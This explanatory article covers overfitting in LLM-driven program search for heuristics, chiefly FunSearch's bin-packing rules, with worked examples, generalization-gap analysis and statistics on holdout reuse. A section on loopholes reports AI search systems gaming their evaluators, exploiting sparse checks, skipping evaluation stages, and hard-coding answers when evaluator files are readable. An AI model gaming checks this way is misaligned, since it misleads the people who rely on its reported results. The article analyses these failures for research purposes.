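# Overfitting of machine-discovered heuristics to benchmark instances and fixed problem sizes

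## What it means for a discovered heuristic to overfit

A heuristic is a rule or program that gives good, but not provably best, solutions to a problem. Engineers have written heuristics by hand for decades, for tasks such as loading containers, ordering jobs on a machine or planning delivery routes, because finding the best solution to a large problem can take too long to be practical. Program search automates the writing. A language model proposes candidate programs, and a program called the evaluator runs each one on chosen inputs and scores it. The search then builds new candidates from the ones that scored well.

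Automated searches have found heuristics that beat the standard hand-written ones, but some of these heuristics do much worse when the inputs change. A heuristic has overfitted when its score on the inputs used to guide the search overstates its performance on the inputs for which people claim it works.

### The search loop

FunSearch, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in December 2023, made program search well known. The technology is now dated, but its loop is still the easiest to follow, and other researchers have since analyzed its bin-packing rules in unusual detail. The user supplies an evaluator and a mostly fixed starting program, with one short function left open for rewriting (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*). The system then repeats four steps.

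1. Propose. The system draws two programs from its store, favouring high scores and short code, and places them in a prompt in order of score. The language model writes the next version.
2. Run. The evaluator executes the new program on a set of instances. An instance is one concrete input to the problem, such as one list of items to pack.
3. Score. The evaluator combines the results on the separate instances into a single number, for example their mean. Programs that crash, exceed their time or memory limit, or return an invalid answer drop out.
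4. Select. The remaining programs enter the store, which consists of several separately evolving groups. Every four hours the system empties the worse half of the groups and restarts each of them from a top program of a surviving group.

FunSearch's published results took on the order of a million model samples, and the scores were the only new information about the problem to enter the loop. These scores are computed on the scoring instances, and any peculiarity of those instances favours the same programs in every round.

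Later systems kept the same loop but changed its components. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, rewrites whole files of code and needs thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025). More recent systems replace the single language model call with a coding agent that edits files and runs its own tests before it submits anything. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lets such agents experiment freely between submissions, and one run of the system scores only 90 candidates besides the starting program.

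Total evaluation time is the number of candidates times the number of instances times the running time per instance. With a million candidates, one extra second of evaluation per candidate adds about 278 processor-hours. FunSearch typically had 150 evaluators working in parallel, so that second would lengthen a search by almost two hours. This gives researchers a reason to use few, small instances. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) report in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* that FunSearch scored one packing rule on 20 lists of 120 items and another on 5 lists of 5,000 items. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) also used five lists of 5,000 items to score packing rules from *Evolution of Heuristics*, a rival method that needs far fewer model calls.

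Small instances can be a deliberate compromise. *Discovering Heuristics with Large Language Models (LLMs) for Mixed-Integer Programs* (2025) describes a search for rules that order jobs on one machine to keep total lateness low. Its evaluator used 10,000 instances, but each had only 25 jobs. Larger instances produced rules that generalized better, but they took longer to evaluate, which left time for fewer rounds of search. The choice of 25 jobs was a balance between the two, based on preliminary trials.

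Keeping the instances fixed also makes the comparison between candidates fair, because they all face identical inputs. If the evaluator drew fresh lists for every candidate, a program could outscore its rival by getting easier lists. The drawback of a fixed set is that a program can come out ahead because it suits those particular lists.

### Packing a short list by hand

In online bin packing, items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go permanently into a bin of fixed capacity before the next one arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. The usual baselines are two simple heuristics, first-fit and best-fit. First-fit puts the item into the earliest-opened bin with enough room, and best-fit puts it into the bin where it leaves the least room. Both open a new bin only when the item fits in no open bin.

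When items of size 5, 7, 3 and 5 are packed in that order into bins of capacity 10, first-fit uses three bins and best-fit uses two. Both put the first 5 in one bin and the 7 in another, because they don't fit together. First-fit then puts the 3 with the 5, which leaves gaps of 2 and 3, so the last 5 needs a third bin. Best-fit puts the 3 with the 7, which fills that bin exactly, and the last 5 fills the other.

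Scoring these results requires a lower bound on the number of bins. The simplest is the total item size divided by the bin capacity, here 20/10 = 2. The score, called excess bins, is the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeds this bound, so lower is better. First-fit scores 50% and best-fit scores 0%. On the second list in the table, which has the same total size, the two scores are reversed.

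| List (capacity 10) | Heuristic | Contents of the bins | Excess bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 7, 3, 5 | first-fit | 5+3, 7, 5 | 50% |
| 5, 7, 3, 5 | best-fit | 5+5, 7+3 | 0% |
| 6, 7, 2, 3, 2 | first-fit | 6+2+2, 7+3 | 0% |
| 6, 7, 2, 3, 2 | best-fit | 6+3, 7+2, 2 | 50% |

Published figures use different lower bounds. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) divides total size by capacity, as above. The FunSearch results use a tighter bound, L2, which also accounts for items too large to share a bin. For example, three items of size 6 have a total size of 18, so the first bound gives two bins of capacity 10. No two of these items fit in one bin, so L2 correctly gives three. Both bounds apply to a packer who knows the whole list in advance, so even an excellent online rule will normally show some excess.

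FunSearch searched for only one part of a packing program, the priority function, which scores every possible placement of an item. The function takes the size of the new item and the space remaining in each bin, and the program puts the item in the bin with the highest score. The search started from best-fit, whose priority function scores each bin by minus the space left over. It returned functions that used fewer bins than best-fit on the paper's own test lists.

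### The generalization gap

The two lists above are enough to show how a search can go wrong, given some notation. Let $s(h,x)$ be the score of heuristic $h$ on instance $x$, with higher being better; for packing, take minus the excess bins. Let $S=\{x_1,\dots,x_m\}$ be the scoring instances, drawn from a distribution $D$. The evaluator reports the average

$$\hat P(h;S)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s(h,x_i).$$

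What a user cares about is the expected score over the target population, meaning all the instances on which someone claims the heuristic works. Write $T$ for the distribution of that population and $P(h;T)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}[s(h,x)]$ for the expected score. *PathWise* (2026), a paper on heuristic design with language models, defines performance in the same way, as an expectation over a distribution of instances. The generalization gap is the difference, and it splits into two parts:

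$$\hat P(h;S)-P(h;T)=\underbrace{\big[\hat P(h;S)-P(h;D)\big]}_{\text{luck on a finite sample}}+\underbrace{\big[P(h;D)-P(h;T)\big]}_{\text{mismatch with the target}}.$$

Suppose the target population contains the two lists in the table in equal proportion. First-fit and best-fit then both have an expected excess of 25%. If an evaluator draws a single list from this population and gets the first, best-fit scores 0%. The gap of 25 percentage points is due entirely to luck, and more draws would have exposed it. Now suppose the evaluator uses a generator that only produces the first list. Best-fit again scores 0%, but the 25-point gap is now due entirely to mismatch, and more draws from the same generator would not reduce it. This is distribution shift, a difference between the distribution that produced the scoring instances and the one encountered in use. A change in problem size, such as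 the number of items or the bin capacity, is also a mismatch.

If a heuristic is fixed in advance, the sampling error in its score on a random sample $S$ averages out to zero. A search, however, keeps a program because it scored well on $S$, so among many programs of similar merit, the top scorer tends to be one whose score is inflated by chance. This inflation can be larger when the search compares more candidates on the same few instances.

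The split follows *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), which calls the first part the adaptivity gap and the second the distribution gap. (It uses "generalization gap" more narrowly, for the random error of a fresh test set.) Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two image recognition benchmarks, repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could, and ran old and new models on them. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on one benchmark and 11% to 14% on the other. They attributed the drop to the second part, concluding that the new images were slightly harder. A decade of tuning against the same test images could have produced a large first part, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the models with the best original scores tended to lose the least.

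That finding is somewhat reassuring for people who reuse benchmarks, but it probably does not apply to program search. The image benchmarks had thousands of test images, and the number of models tested on them was limited to what a few hundred researchers were willing to try. A packing search may choose the best of a million programs using only five lists of items, although a list of 5,000 items averages out some of the luck. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) provides direct evidence of overfitting in program search. It took programs that four search systems had evolved for ten problems from AtCoder, a programming-contest site, and rescored them on the private tests that AtCoder uses for judging. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems on which they had scores. On one problem, a system called ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost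 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while another, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606. The public and private tests belong to the same contest problem, so the overfitting is more likely due to luck on a finite sample than to a mismatch between the two sets of tests.

The image study also shows why a drop in score proves little by itself, since the new instances may be harder for every method. Researchers usually check this by running a fixed baseline, such as best-fit, on the same instances. If the baseline's excess rises as much as the discovered rule's, the rule has kept its lead, which is normally what the original claim was about.

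### Specialists, loopholes and broken programs

Three other things get mixed up with overfitting, and each calls for a different response.

A heuristic can be deliberately specialized without overfitting. A specialist is good on a narrow class of instances, whereas a generalist is good on many classes. A warehouse that ships the same range of boxes every day may well want a specialist, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues expected "automatically tailored algorithms" to become common practice. If the target population is that warehouse's orders, a rule's failure on other instances is not a generalization gap. Sim and colleagues accept this but object to the cost. They cite an estimate of $800 to $1,400 for one FunSearch experiment, whereas best-fit is free, so a specialist has to recover that cost within its niche.

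A program can also score well by exploiting a loophole, which is a fault in the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve do this and call it a "cheating phenomenon". In one of their examples, a function must satisfy a condition such as being positive everywhere, but the evaluator checks only a finite set of points. A program can then score well with a function that dips below zero between those points. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes candidates for a failure-detection task that skipped a stage of the evaluation and got high scores without doing the full job. Such scores are wrong even on the scoring instances, regardless of how well the program generalizes. In the notation above, the evaluator computes something other than $s$. Adding instances does not help if they all have the same loophole, so someone has to repair the evaluator.

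Cheng and colleagues list overfitting and loophole exploitation as separate failures, and they put programs with hard-coded behaviour under overfitting. That seems right, because a program that stores good packings for the 20 scoring lists does pack those lists well, and testing it on one new list will reveal the problem. A coding agent has the opportunity to write such a program whenever it can read the evaluator's files. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, found that several current systems leave those files readable, that some even direct their components to them, and that letting the agent take part in judging inflates the score.

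An incorrect program crashes or produces an illegal packing, such as 11 units in a bin of capacity 10, whereas an overfitted packing rule produces a legal packing that uses too many bins. The evaluator removes an incorrect program if the error occurs on a scoring instance. A bug triggered only by an unusual input, such as a division by zero when an item exactly fills a bin, can go undetected during the search and first appear in use, where it looks like poor generalization. The fix is to correct the code or guard against that input.

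### Overfitted to what?

Whether a heuristic overfits depends on the target distribution $T$, which is chosen by the person making the claim. Three bin-packing studies chose different targets. Peng and colleagues scored candidates on 100 hidden lists of 120 items, with sizes drawn uniformly between 20 and 100, and then tested the winners on new lists with the same size distribution. These new lists are held-out instances, meaning that they influence neither the search nor the choice of winner. Because the claim covers only that distribution, the mismatch term is zero by definition, and the test measures only how much luck contributed to the winners' scores. Romera-Paredes and colleagues claimed that their rule also works on longer lists than those used in the search, and tested it on such lists. Sim and colleagues asked about bin packing in general and assembled 12 datasets with widely varying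 item sizes and capacities. The same heuristic can pass the first test and fail the third without contradiction, because the tests use different targets.

Constructions at a fixed size are an extreme case because the result doesn't need to generalize. AlphaEvolve's "search mode" looks for the best object at one size, such as a packing of exactly 11 shapes. Once someone has verified the object, it proves its bound regardless of how the program would perform at size 12. In "generalizer mode", the goal is a program that works for every size. The evaluator scores the program on a range of sizes, but the claim also covers infinitely many sizes that were never tested.

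The mismatch tends to take one of four forms. A heuristic may fit one item distribution, as with packing rules that, in the words of Sim and colleagues, "generalise within this distribution but not across distributions". It may fit one problem size. The FunSearch rule evolved on lists of 120 items does worse on average than best-fit on lists of fewer than about 90. It may fit one set of traces, which are recordings of real workloads that an evaluator replays. Cheng and colleagues saw rules for renting cheap, interruptible cloud machines perform very poorly on availability patterns absent from the search. Finally, it may fit one dimension, so that a program that builds a record-sized set in that dimension may build an unremarkable one in the next.

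## Reading the code of an evolved bin-packing rule

A packing rule's priority function is often only a few lines long, so a reader may be able to find out what the rule relies on before testing it on anything new. Herrmann and Pallez tried this with the rules from FunSearch. They worked out which placements each rule makes and which it never makes, then what must be true of the items for those choices to save bins, which can also be used to predict where the rule will fail.

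### c12: gaps of 8 to 21 units

The rule that Herrmann and Pallez call c12 is for bins of capacity 150 and whole-number item sizes spread uniformly from 20 to 100. Its code is a list of thresholds on one quantity, the space left in a bin after the new item goes in.

| Space left after placement | Score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 | first choice |
| 3 | 3 | next choice |
| 4 or 5 | 2 | next choice |
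| 6 or 7 | 1 | next choice |
| 8 to 21 | 0.90 to 0.98 | never chosen |
| 22 or more | 0.99 | earliest such bin, if no tighter fit exists |

The "never chosen" row arises because an empty bin is always available. Even an item of size 100 leaves 50 units in an empty bin, so it always scores 0.99. A bin where the item would leave 8 to 21 units scores at most 0.98, so the rule never chooses it. The code assigns four different scores within that range, but the differences never affect a placement. Herrmann and Pallez point out that ten lines of the function could be removed.

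In effect, c12 puts an item in a bin where it would leave at most 7 units free, much as best-fit would. If no such bin exists, it uses the earliest-opened bin that would still have more than 21 units free, as first-fit would. If there is no bin of either kind, it opens a new one. To check this reading, Herrmann and Pallez wrote it as a separate rule and ran it and c12 on 1,000 lists of 500 items. They used the same number of bins on 68.8% of the lists and never differed by more than one bin. Both used about 2.0% fewer bins than best-fit on average.

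A short example shows how c12 saves bins. Suppose a bin holds an item of size 90, which leaves 60 units free, and an item of size 50 arrives. Best-fit puts the 50 in the same bin, leaving 10 units that can never be filled because no item is smaller than 20. c12 opens a second bin for the 50 instead. If the next two items are 60 and 100, c12 puts the 60 with the 90 and the 100 with the 50, which fills both bins exactly. Best-fit needs three bins, because the 60 and the 100 don't fit together.

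Now suppose that items of size 5 also occur, and the list is 90, 50, 5, 5. Best-fit again leaves 10 units after the second item, but the two small items fill them, so one bin holds the whole list. c12 opens a second bin for the 50 and therefore uses twice as many bins as necessary. Its code is the same in both cases, and the only difference is that later items can now fill a gap of 10 units.

### c14: code that hides the behaviour

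c14 is for bins of capacity 100 and item sizes from a Weibull distribution, a family of curves that Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose because it resembles many real scheduling workloads. With their settings (shape 3, scale 45) the average size is about 40. The function has only three lines of calculation. Write $s$ for the item size, $b$ for the free space in a bin and $c$ for the capacity. For each bin with enough room, c14 does the following.

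1. It computes a score equal to $f(s,b)=\frac{(c-b)^2}{s}+\frac{(s+1)\,b^2}{s^3}$, which is large for a nearly full bin and falls almost steadily as free space grows.
2. It reverses the sign of this score unless the item would fill the bin exactly.
3. It subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin just before it in the list.

Without the third step, the rule would use a perfect fit if there is one and otherwise open a new bin. The subtraction makes a bin's score depend on its neighbour, which has nothing to do with how well the item fits. For example, an item of size 40 might arrive when two bins are open, one with 70 units free and the other with 90. If the bin with 70 free comes first in the list, the bin with 90 free scores about 18 and the next empty bin about 1, so the item goes into the bin with 90 free. If the two open bins swap places, the bin with 90 free scores about −8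 and the next empty bin about 19, so c14 opens a new bin even though the free space in each bin is the same as before.

Herrmann and Pallez think reading the code stops helping at the subtraction, so they switched to experiments. After the subtraction, a bin tends to score well if it is fairly empty and the bin before it is fairly full. That suggested a comparison with worst-fit, a simple heuristic that puts each item into the emptiest open bin with enough room. They ran c14 on 50,000 items and checked what worst-fit would have done with each item, given the same open bins. When both rules used an open bin, they usually picked the same one. The rules disagreed mainly when c14 opened a new bin and worst-fit would have used an open one, which happened often.

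They then found that in those disagreements, worst-fit's choice would usually have left less than about 20 units of space. So c14 roughly follows this rule: take a perfect fit if there is one, otherwise take the emptiest open bin if more than 20 units would remain in it, and otherwise open a new bin. The number 20 appears nowhere in the code. Herrmann and Pallez warn that this summary is looser than the one for c12, and that the real c14 departs from it noticeably.

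The same procedure should work on other heuristics that make one decision at a time, even when nobody can follow their code. One runs the discovered rule, compares each of its choices with the choice a simple rule would make, and records the situation whenever the two differ. The choice of simple rule matters, though. Herrmann and Pallez say they show only their successful experiments, and that understanding c14 took several attempts.

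They also examined the rule from *Evolution of Heuristics*, evolved on the same five Weibull lists as c14, and found it hard to explain. It is less opaque than c14 in one respect, because a bin's score depends only on the item and that bin's free space. Write $d=b-s$ for the space left after placement. Apart from a constant, the score is

$$\frac{b}{(e^{d}+0.7)\,e^{d}}+\frac{s}{b}\sqrt{d},$$

plus a bonus of 0.5 when $b$ is more than four times $s$. For an item of size 40 and capacity 100, an empty bin scores 3.10. Bins where the item would leave 0 or 1 units score above 5, bins where it would leave 2 to 26 score below 3.10, and bins where it would leave 27 to 59 score slightly above 3.10. For this item size, then, the rule accepts a very tight fit or a roomy one and never anything in between. Two search systems had arrived at the same basic strategy in three very different-looking functions.

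### The two conditions for a saving

Herrmann and Pallez argue that the rule outperforms best-fit because the lists contain many items, but few that are small enough to fit into the gaps the rule avoids.

The size-5 example broke the condition that there be few small items. No item on c12's lists is smaller than 20. Herrmann and Pallez reported in a July 2025 talk, *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics*, that 8.4% of the items on c14's lists are smaller than 20. A gap of 15 units on a Weibull list is therefore not quite useless, but it will probably stay open for a long time.

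The rule needs many items because it keeps bins open until an item arrives that fits tightly. In the earlier example, an item of size 53 to 60 would fit tightly in the bin with 60 units free. That range covers 8 of the 81 possible sizes, so each new item has about a 10% chance of falling in it. The chance that none of the next 10 items does is 35%, and for the next 50 items it is about 0.5%. In practice, those items may go into other half-full bins, and this bin can also take items of size 20 to 38. If the list ends early, every half-empty bin still counts as a whole bin.

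This explains the crossover near 90 items, below which c12 does worse on average than best-fit. The published FunSearch results fit this explanation. On the OR-Library benchmarks, a public collection of test problems, Romera-Paredes and colleagues found 5.30% excess bins for their rule and 5.81% for best-fit on lists of 120 items. With 1,000 items, the figures were 2.47% and 4.94%. The widening lead is evidence that the rule generalizes to larger problems, as Romera-Paredes and colleagues argued. But the same mechanism makes the rule a poor choice for short lists, and their table has no list shorter than 120 items.

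Asta, Özcan and Parkes (2016) had found this effect earlier. In *CHAMP*, they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidates, to evolve packing rules in the form of tables that score every combination of item size and free space. In one experiment with bins of capacity 9 and item sizes from 1 to 9, best-fit beat the best evolved table on lists of 50 items, but the evolved tables beat best-fit on lists of a million or more. They call this a "horizon effect", meaning that the best way to pack the end of a list differs from the best way to pack the middle. A search that scores rules on many short lists can therefore find a different rule from one that scores them on a single long list, even if the total number of items is the same.

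Anyone who wants to use c12 can check both conditions on their own data in a few minutes by counting the items in each list and the items smaller than about 20. Lists that pass this check can still have a mix of sizes that the rule packs poorly.

### A two-parameter replacement

Herrmann and Pallez turned what they had found into a family of rules with two thresholds, $a$ and $b$. (From here on, $b$ is a threshold and no longer the free space in a bin.)

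1. If the item fits somewhere with at most $a$ units to spare, put it in the tightest such bin.
2. Otherwise, consider only the bins where at least about $b$ units would remain, and choose among them by first-fit, best-fit or worst-fit.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

This is nearly c12 when the middle step uses first-fit, with $a=7$ and $b=22$. Herrmann and Pallez tuned the thresholds by trying many pairs of values on random lists. Several pairs performed about equally well, so the saving doesn't depend on exact values. The table gives the best version's average advantage across 1,000 lists.

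| Items and capacity | Best ab-rule | Fewer bins than FunSearch's rule | Fewer bins than the *Evolution of Heuristics* rule | Fewer bins than best-fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform 20 to 100, capacity 150 | first-fit, $a=5$, $b=24$ | 0.71% (c12) | not applicable | 2.71% |
| Weibull, capacity 100 | worst-fit, $a=1$, $b=21$ | 0.12% (c14) | 0.15% | 3.39% |

The rule beats the machine-discovered rules by small margins, and by tiny ones on the Weibull lists, but even matching them is striking for a rule this simple. All the experiments, including the tuning, took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas the searches that found the other rules needed thousands or millions of language model calls.

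Herrmann and Pallez also tested other uniform and Weibull distributions, and the best ab-rule beat every competitor on each of them. On one Weibull distribution, c14 did so badly that its results fell outside the plotted range. However, they chose $a$ and $b$ separately for each distribution and left c12 and c14 unchanged. The comparison therefore shows that the ab-template is easy to retune, but gives little evidence of how well a fixed pair of thresholds would work on new items. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge this, and say that an ab-rule with fixed thresholds is as specialized as c12 or c14. A like-for-like comparison would rerun FunSearch on every new distribution, which would take much more computation. In their talk, they gave a formula for rescaling the thresholds on uniform lists, $a=x/3$ and $b=x+1$, where $x$ is the size of the smallest item. At $x=20$, the formula comes close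 to c12's numbers.

The ab-rules also fail, as their design suggests, when every item is very small. If every item has size 1, for example, the rule fills each bin to about $c-b$ and then opens a new one, because another item would leave less than $b$ units free. A perfect packer would fill all $c$ units, so the rule uses about $c/(c-b)$ times as many bins as necessary. For $c=100$ and $b=21$ this is $100/79\approx1.27$, or 27% too many.

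Herrmann and Pallez give this ratio as the extent to which performance can degrade, but the rule in their code can do worse. Suppose that every item has size 40, with $c=100$, $a=1$ and $b=21$. Two items in one bin would leave 20 units, which is more than $a$ and less than $b$, so the rule gives every item its own bin. Best-fit puts two in each bin and needs half as many bins. c12 also uses a separate bin for each item in a long run of items of size 70 at capacity 150, because a pair would leave 10 units. FunSearch evolved c12 for items between 20 and 100, so checking that new items stay in that range would miss this failure, which comes from the mixture of sizes.

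### Was it a mathematical discovery?

The measured improvement over best-fit is undisputed. *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models* (2025) separately re-tested FunSearch's rule and also found it ahead of best-fit on all four OR-Library sets. Researchers disagree about whether the improvement was new or difficult to achieve, and whether people can learn anything from the code.

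The strongest claims in the FunSearch paper concern cap sets, which are large sets of points with no three in a line, rather than bin packing. In the abstract, Romera-Paredes and colleagues cite their cap-set results to support their claim of discoveries on "established open problems". Google DeepMind (2023) made the same distinction in its announcement, using bin packing "to demonstrate the practical usefulness" of the system. Criticism of the bin-packing work therefore does not affect the cap-set result. But Romera-Paredes and colleagues use the phrase "mathematical discoveries" in their title without that distinction, and in the introduction they claim better algorithms on "well-studied distributions of interest".

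Herrmann and Pallez deny that the distributions were well studied. They found no earlier work on online packing with item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, or from a uniform distribution with a positive minimum, and suspect that researchers had not thought these cases important. They argue that FunSearch beat best-fit because nobody had seriously tried before, and that the success of a two-parameter rule suggests the task was easy.

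They seem to be right that it was easy, but at least one of the two distributions had already been studied. Asta and colleagues had evolved a rule for c12's exact setting, a capacity of 150 and uniform item sizes from 20 to 100. On lists of 100,000 items, their rule filled bins to 97.88% on average, against 95.82% for best-fit, so it used about 2.1% fewer bins. That is close to c12's 2.0% on lists of 500 items, although the different list lengths prevent an exact comparison. Neither Romera-Paredes and colleagues nor Herrmann and Pallez cite this work. It weakens both the critics' claim that nobody had asked the question and the claim that FunSearch's result on uniform items was new.

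The idea appeared earlier in *Policy Matrix Evolution for Generation of Heuristics* (Özcan and Parkes, 2011), which began with bins of capacity 6 and items of size 2 or 3. A 2 and a 3 together leave one unit that nothing can fill, so the best policy is never to mix them. Best-fit mixes them and fills bins to only 92%, while the separating rule fills them almost completely. For larger problems, Özcan and Parkes also attributed the low scores in their evolved tables to placements that leave unusable space. In the later study, Asta and colleagues found that a good rule must sometimes accept such a placement, and that banning them all made packing much worse. The threshold $a$ in the ab-rules has the same function.

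Best-fit may also have been too weak a baseline. *A self-organizing bin packing heuristic* (Csirik, Johnson and colleagues, 1999) had proposed an online rule for items with a finite set of possible sizes, such as whole numbers from 20 to 100, and described its average performance as "surprisingly robust". Neither side of the dispute compared its rules with this one. In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, a sceptical review of FunSearch, Davis (2024) had already said that he could not tell whether first-fit and best-fit were the state of the art.

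The two sides judge readability by different standards. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call a program interpretable if it is easier to read and understand than a list of numbers, and even c14 meets that standard. They also identified the rules' main strategy, which is to use a nearly full bin only when the fit is very tight, avoiding small gaps that would probably never be filled. Herrmann and Pallez require that a user be able to "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". They conclude that someone reading the code of c14 or the *Evolution of Heuristics* rule could not have foreseen that it would beat best-fit, but they found c12's performance relatively easy to interpret. They had been milder in their talk, where they described such rules as interpretable, though perhaps "not that easily".

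Someone deciding whether to use a rule should apply the stricter standard, because they read the code to predict how the rule will behave on other lists. By that standard, c14's code is of little help, and most of the insight into its behavior came from comparing it with worst-fit. Readable code can still be valuable elsewhere. Davis, who thought the excitement about FunSearch unwarranted, was impressed that a mathematician had found a previously unknown symmetry in the cap-set problem by reading one of its programs. He noted that this could not have happened with an opaque system.

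Herrmann and Pallez concede that knowing that a rule better than best-fit existed may have helped them find theirs. They also accept that their study resembles the collaboration Romera-Paredes and colleagues proposed, in which the system produces a program and researchers look for useful features in it. The older evolved tables could have provided a similar hint without a language model, but they were much harder to read. One of the tables Özcan and Parkes evolved in 2011, for bins of capacity 40, has 147 separate scores, while c12 has eleven cases.

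## How many instances to score on and how many to hold back

When a rule's code is as opaque as c14's, people have to judge the rule by its scores, and a search inflates the score of its winner. Suppose a search compares 1,000 candidates that are all equally good. Each candidate's score varies from instance to instance with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the candidates' errors are independent. A score averaged over $m$ instances then has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt m$ points. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner looks about $3.24/\sqrt m$ points better than it is. That is 1.4 points with 5 instances and 0.3 points with 100. The number of candidates has much less effect. With a million candidates, the factor rises only from 3.24 to 4.86.

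Candidates in a real search are far from independent, because most are edited copies of earlier ones and all are scored on the same instances. An unusually easy list of instances raises every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. Only the part of the error that candidates do not share inflates the winner's lead. If the errors of any two candidates have correlation $\rho$, the expected inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At $\rho=0.9$, the 1.4 points become about 0.5.

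Real candidates also differ in merit, so extra instances help the search pick a better program as well as report a more accurate score. Suppose the candidates' true merits have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and there is time for 5,000 evaluations, each running one candidate on one instance. The table compares three ways of dividing these evaluations between candidates and instances, again assuming independent errors.

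| Candidates | Instances per candidate | Winner's true lead over the average candidate | Inflation of the winner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.21 points | 0.97 points |
| 250 | 20 | 1.29 points | 0.26 points |
| 50 | 100 | 1.10 points | 0.04 points |

Scoring on 20 instances instead of 5 means testing only a quarter as many candidates, yet the winner is slightly better and its score is much closer to its true performance. The best split depends on the two standard deviations, which a researcher can estimate from a small pilot run. The calculation treats the candidates as a single batch. In an evolving search, a program that scores well by luck becomes the parent of later ones, so an early mistake can do more harm than it does here.

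### A guarantee for programs fixed in advance

The figures above are averages for normally distributed scores. A guarantee for any distribution starts from Hoeffding's inequality. Let scores lie between 0 and 1, and let $h$ be a program that someone fixed before drawing the $m$ instances. Then

$$\Pr\big(|\hat P(h;S)-P(h;D)|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $N$ fixed programs, the chance that at least one of them is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is no greater than the sum of the $N$ separate chances, which is $2Ne^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. This step is called the union bound. Setting the sum equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

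$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For a million programs, 5 instances and $\delta=0.05$, this bound is 1.32, which is uninformative because scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. With 1,000 instances, the bound is 0.09, compared with 0.04 for a single program. Reducing it to 0.01 for all million programs would take about 87,500 instances.

The formula is often very pessimistic. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) calculated how many fixed models researchers could test on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, with 95% confidence that every measured accuracy is within 1 percentage point of the truth. The formula above gives about 550. Their sharper calculation gives 257,397, largely because the scores of a model with 76% accuracy vary less than the worst case that Hoeffding's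 inequality allows for. Packing scores on long lists probably vary far less than that worst case too. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how the error depends on $N$ and $m$ than for predicting its size.

### Why a search breaks the guarantee

The union bound requires a list of programs chosen without looking at the scores. A search writes each new program in response to earlier scores, so it can overfit much more than the number of programs suggests.

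If 1,000 programs guess at random on 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are coin flips, the luckiest program gets about 55% right. If we then reverse the answers of every program that scored below 50% and let all 1,000 vote on each question, the majority vote gets about 79% of these questions right, but it will get only 50% of new questions right. After the reversals, the programs tend to be right slightly more than half the time on these questions, and the vote combines their small advantages. Counting the vote, there are only 1,001 programs. The formula would limit the error to 7 percentage points if all of them had been fixed in advance, but the vote is off by 29.

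Combining programs in this way resembles a common practice in machine learning, and Mania and colleagues give the general rates. With $k$ fixed models and $n$ test examples, the error in the measured scores is of order $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. If the models are chosen adaptively, that is, in response to earlier results, the error can reach $\sqrt{k/n}$. For a million candidates and 1,000 instances, the second rate provides no guarantee. A program search that asks a language model to merge two high-scoring programs can accumulate chance gains in the same way, but it need not.

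One way to restore a guarantee is to make it cover every program the search could have written. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, note that if the sample is large enough for a whole class of limited complexity, it doesn't matter whether the choice within that class was adaptive. The two-threshold packing rules of Herrmann and Pallez are such a class. For bins of capacity 100, each threshold can take 101 values and the middle step has three versions, which makes 30,603 rules. With 1,000 instances, the formula limits the error to 0.08 for all of these rules at once, however the search chooses among them.

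Free-form code is a much larger class. There are about $96^{500}$ texts of 500 characters, counting the 95 printable ASCII characters and the line break, and guaranteeing an error of 0.1 for all of them would take about 114,000 instances. Most of these texts are not programs, and a language model would write very few of them, so the true requirement is surely much lower, though it is hard to say by how much. Searching within a small template therefore has a statistical advantage as well as needing less computation.

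The other way is to limit how much the researcher learns from the held-out instances. Dwork and colleagues show that if the earlier answers fit into $k$ bits, the analyst can take at most $2^k$ different next steps, and the union bound needs to cover only those. Suppose a researcher checks programs against 1,000 held-out instances ten times and learns only whether each program passed a fixed threshold. Ten such answers allow at most 1,024 different final programs, and the error is at most 0.07. If the researcher sees the exact number of instances solved each time, every answer has 1,001 possible values, and the error bound rises to 0.19.

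Dwork and colleagues base one procedure, SparseValidate, on this counting argument. Another, Thresholdout, relies on differential privacy, which limits how much any single instance can affect the answers. Thresholdout compares a candidate's average on the analyst's working data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the analyst receives a figure with random noise added. The number of checks Thresholdout can handle grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that the number of overfitted candidates grows no faster than the square of that size.

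Blum and Hardt proposed a milder restriction in their Ladder mechanism. As Mania and colleagues summarize it, better guarantees are possible when analysts check only whether a model beats the previous best and ignore every model that does not. A search that always edits its current best program comes close to this if the score is its only feedback. FunSearch does not, because it also builds on programs that never had the best score.

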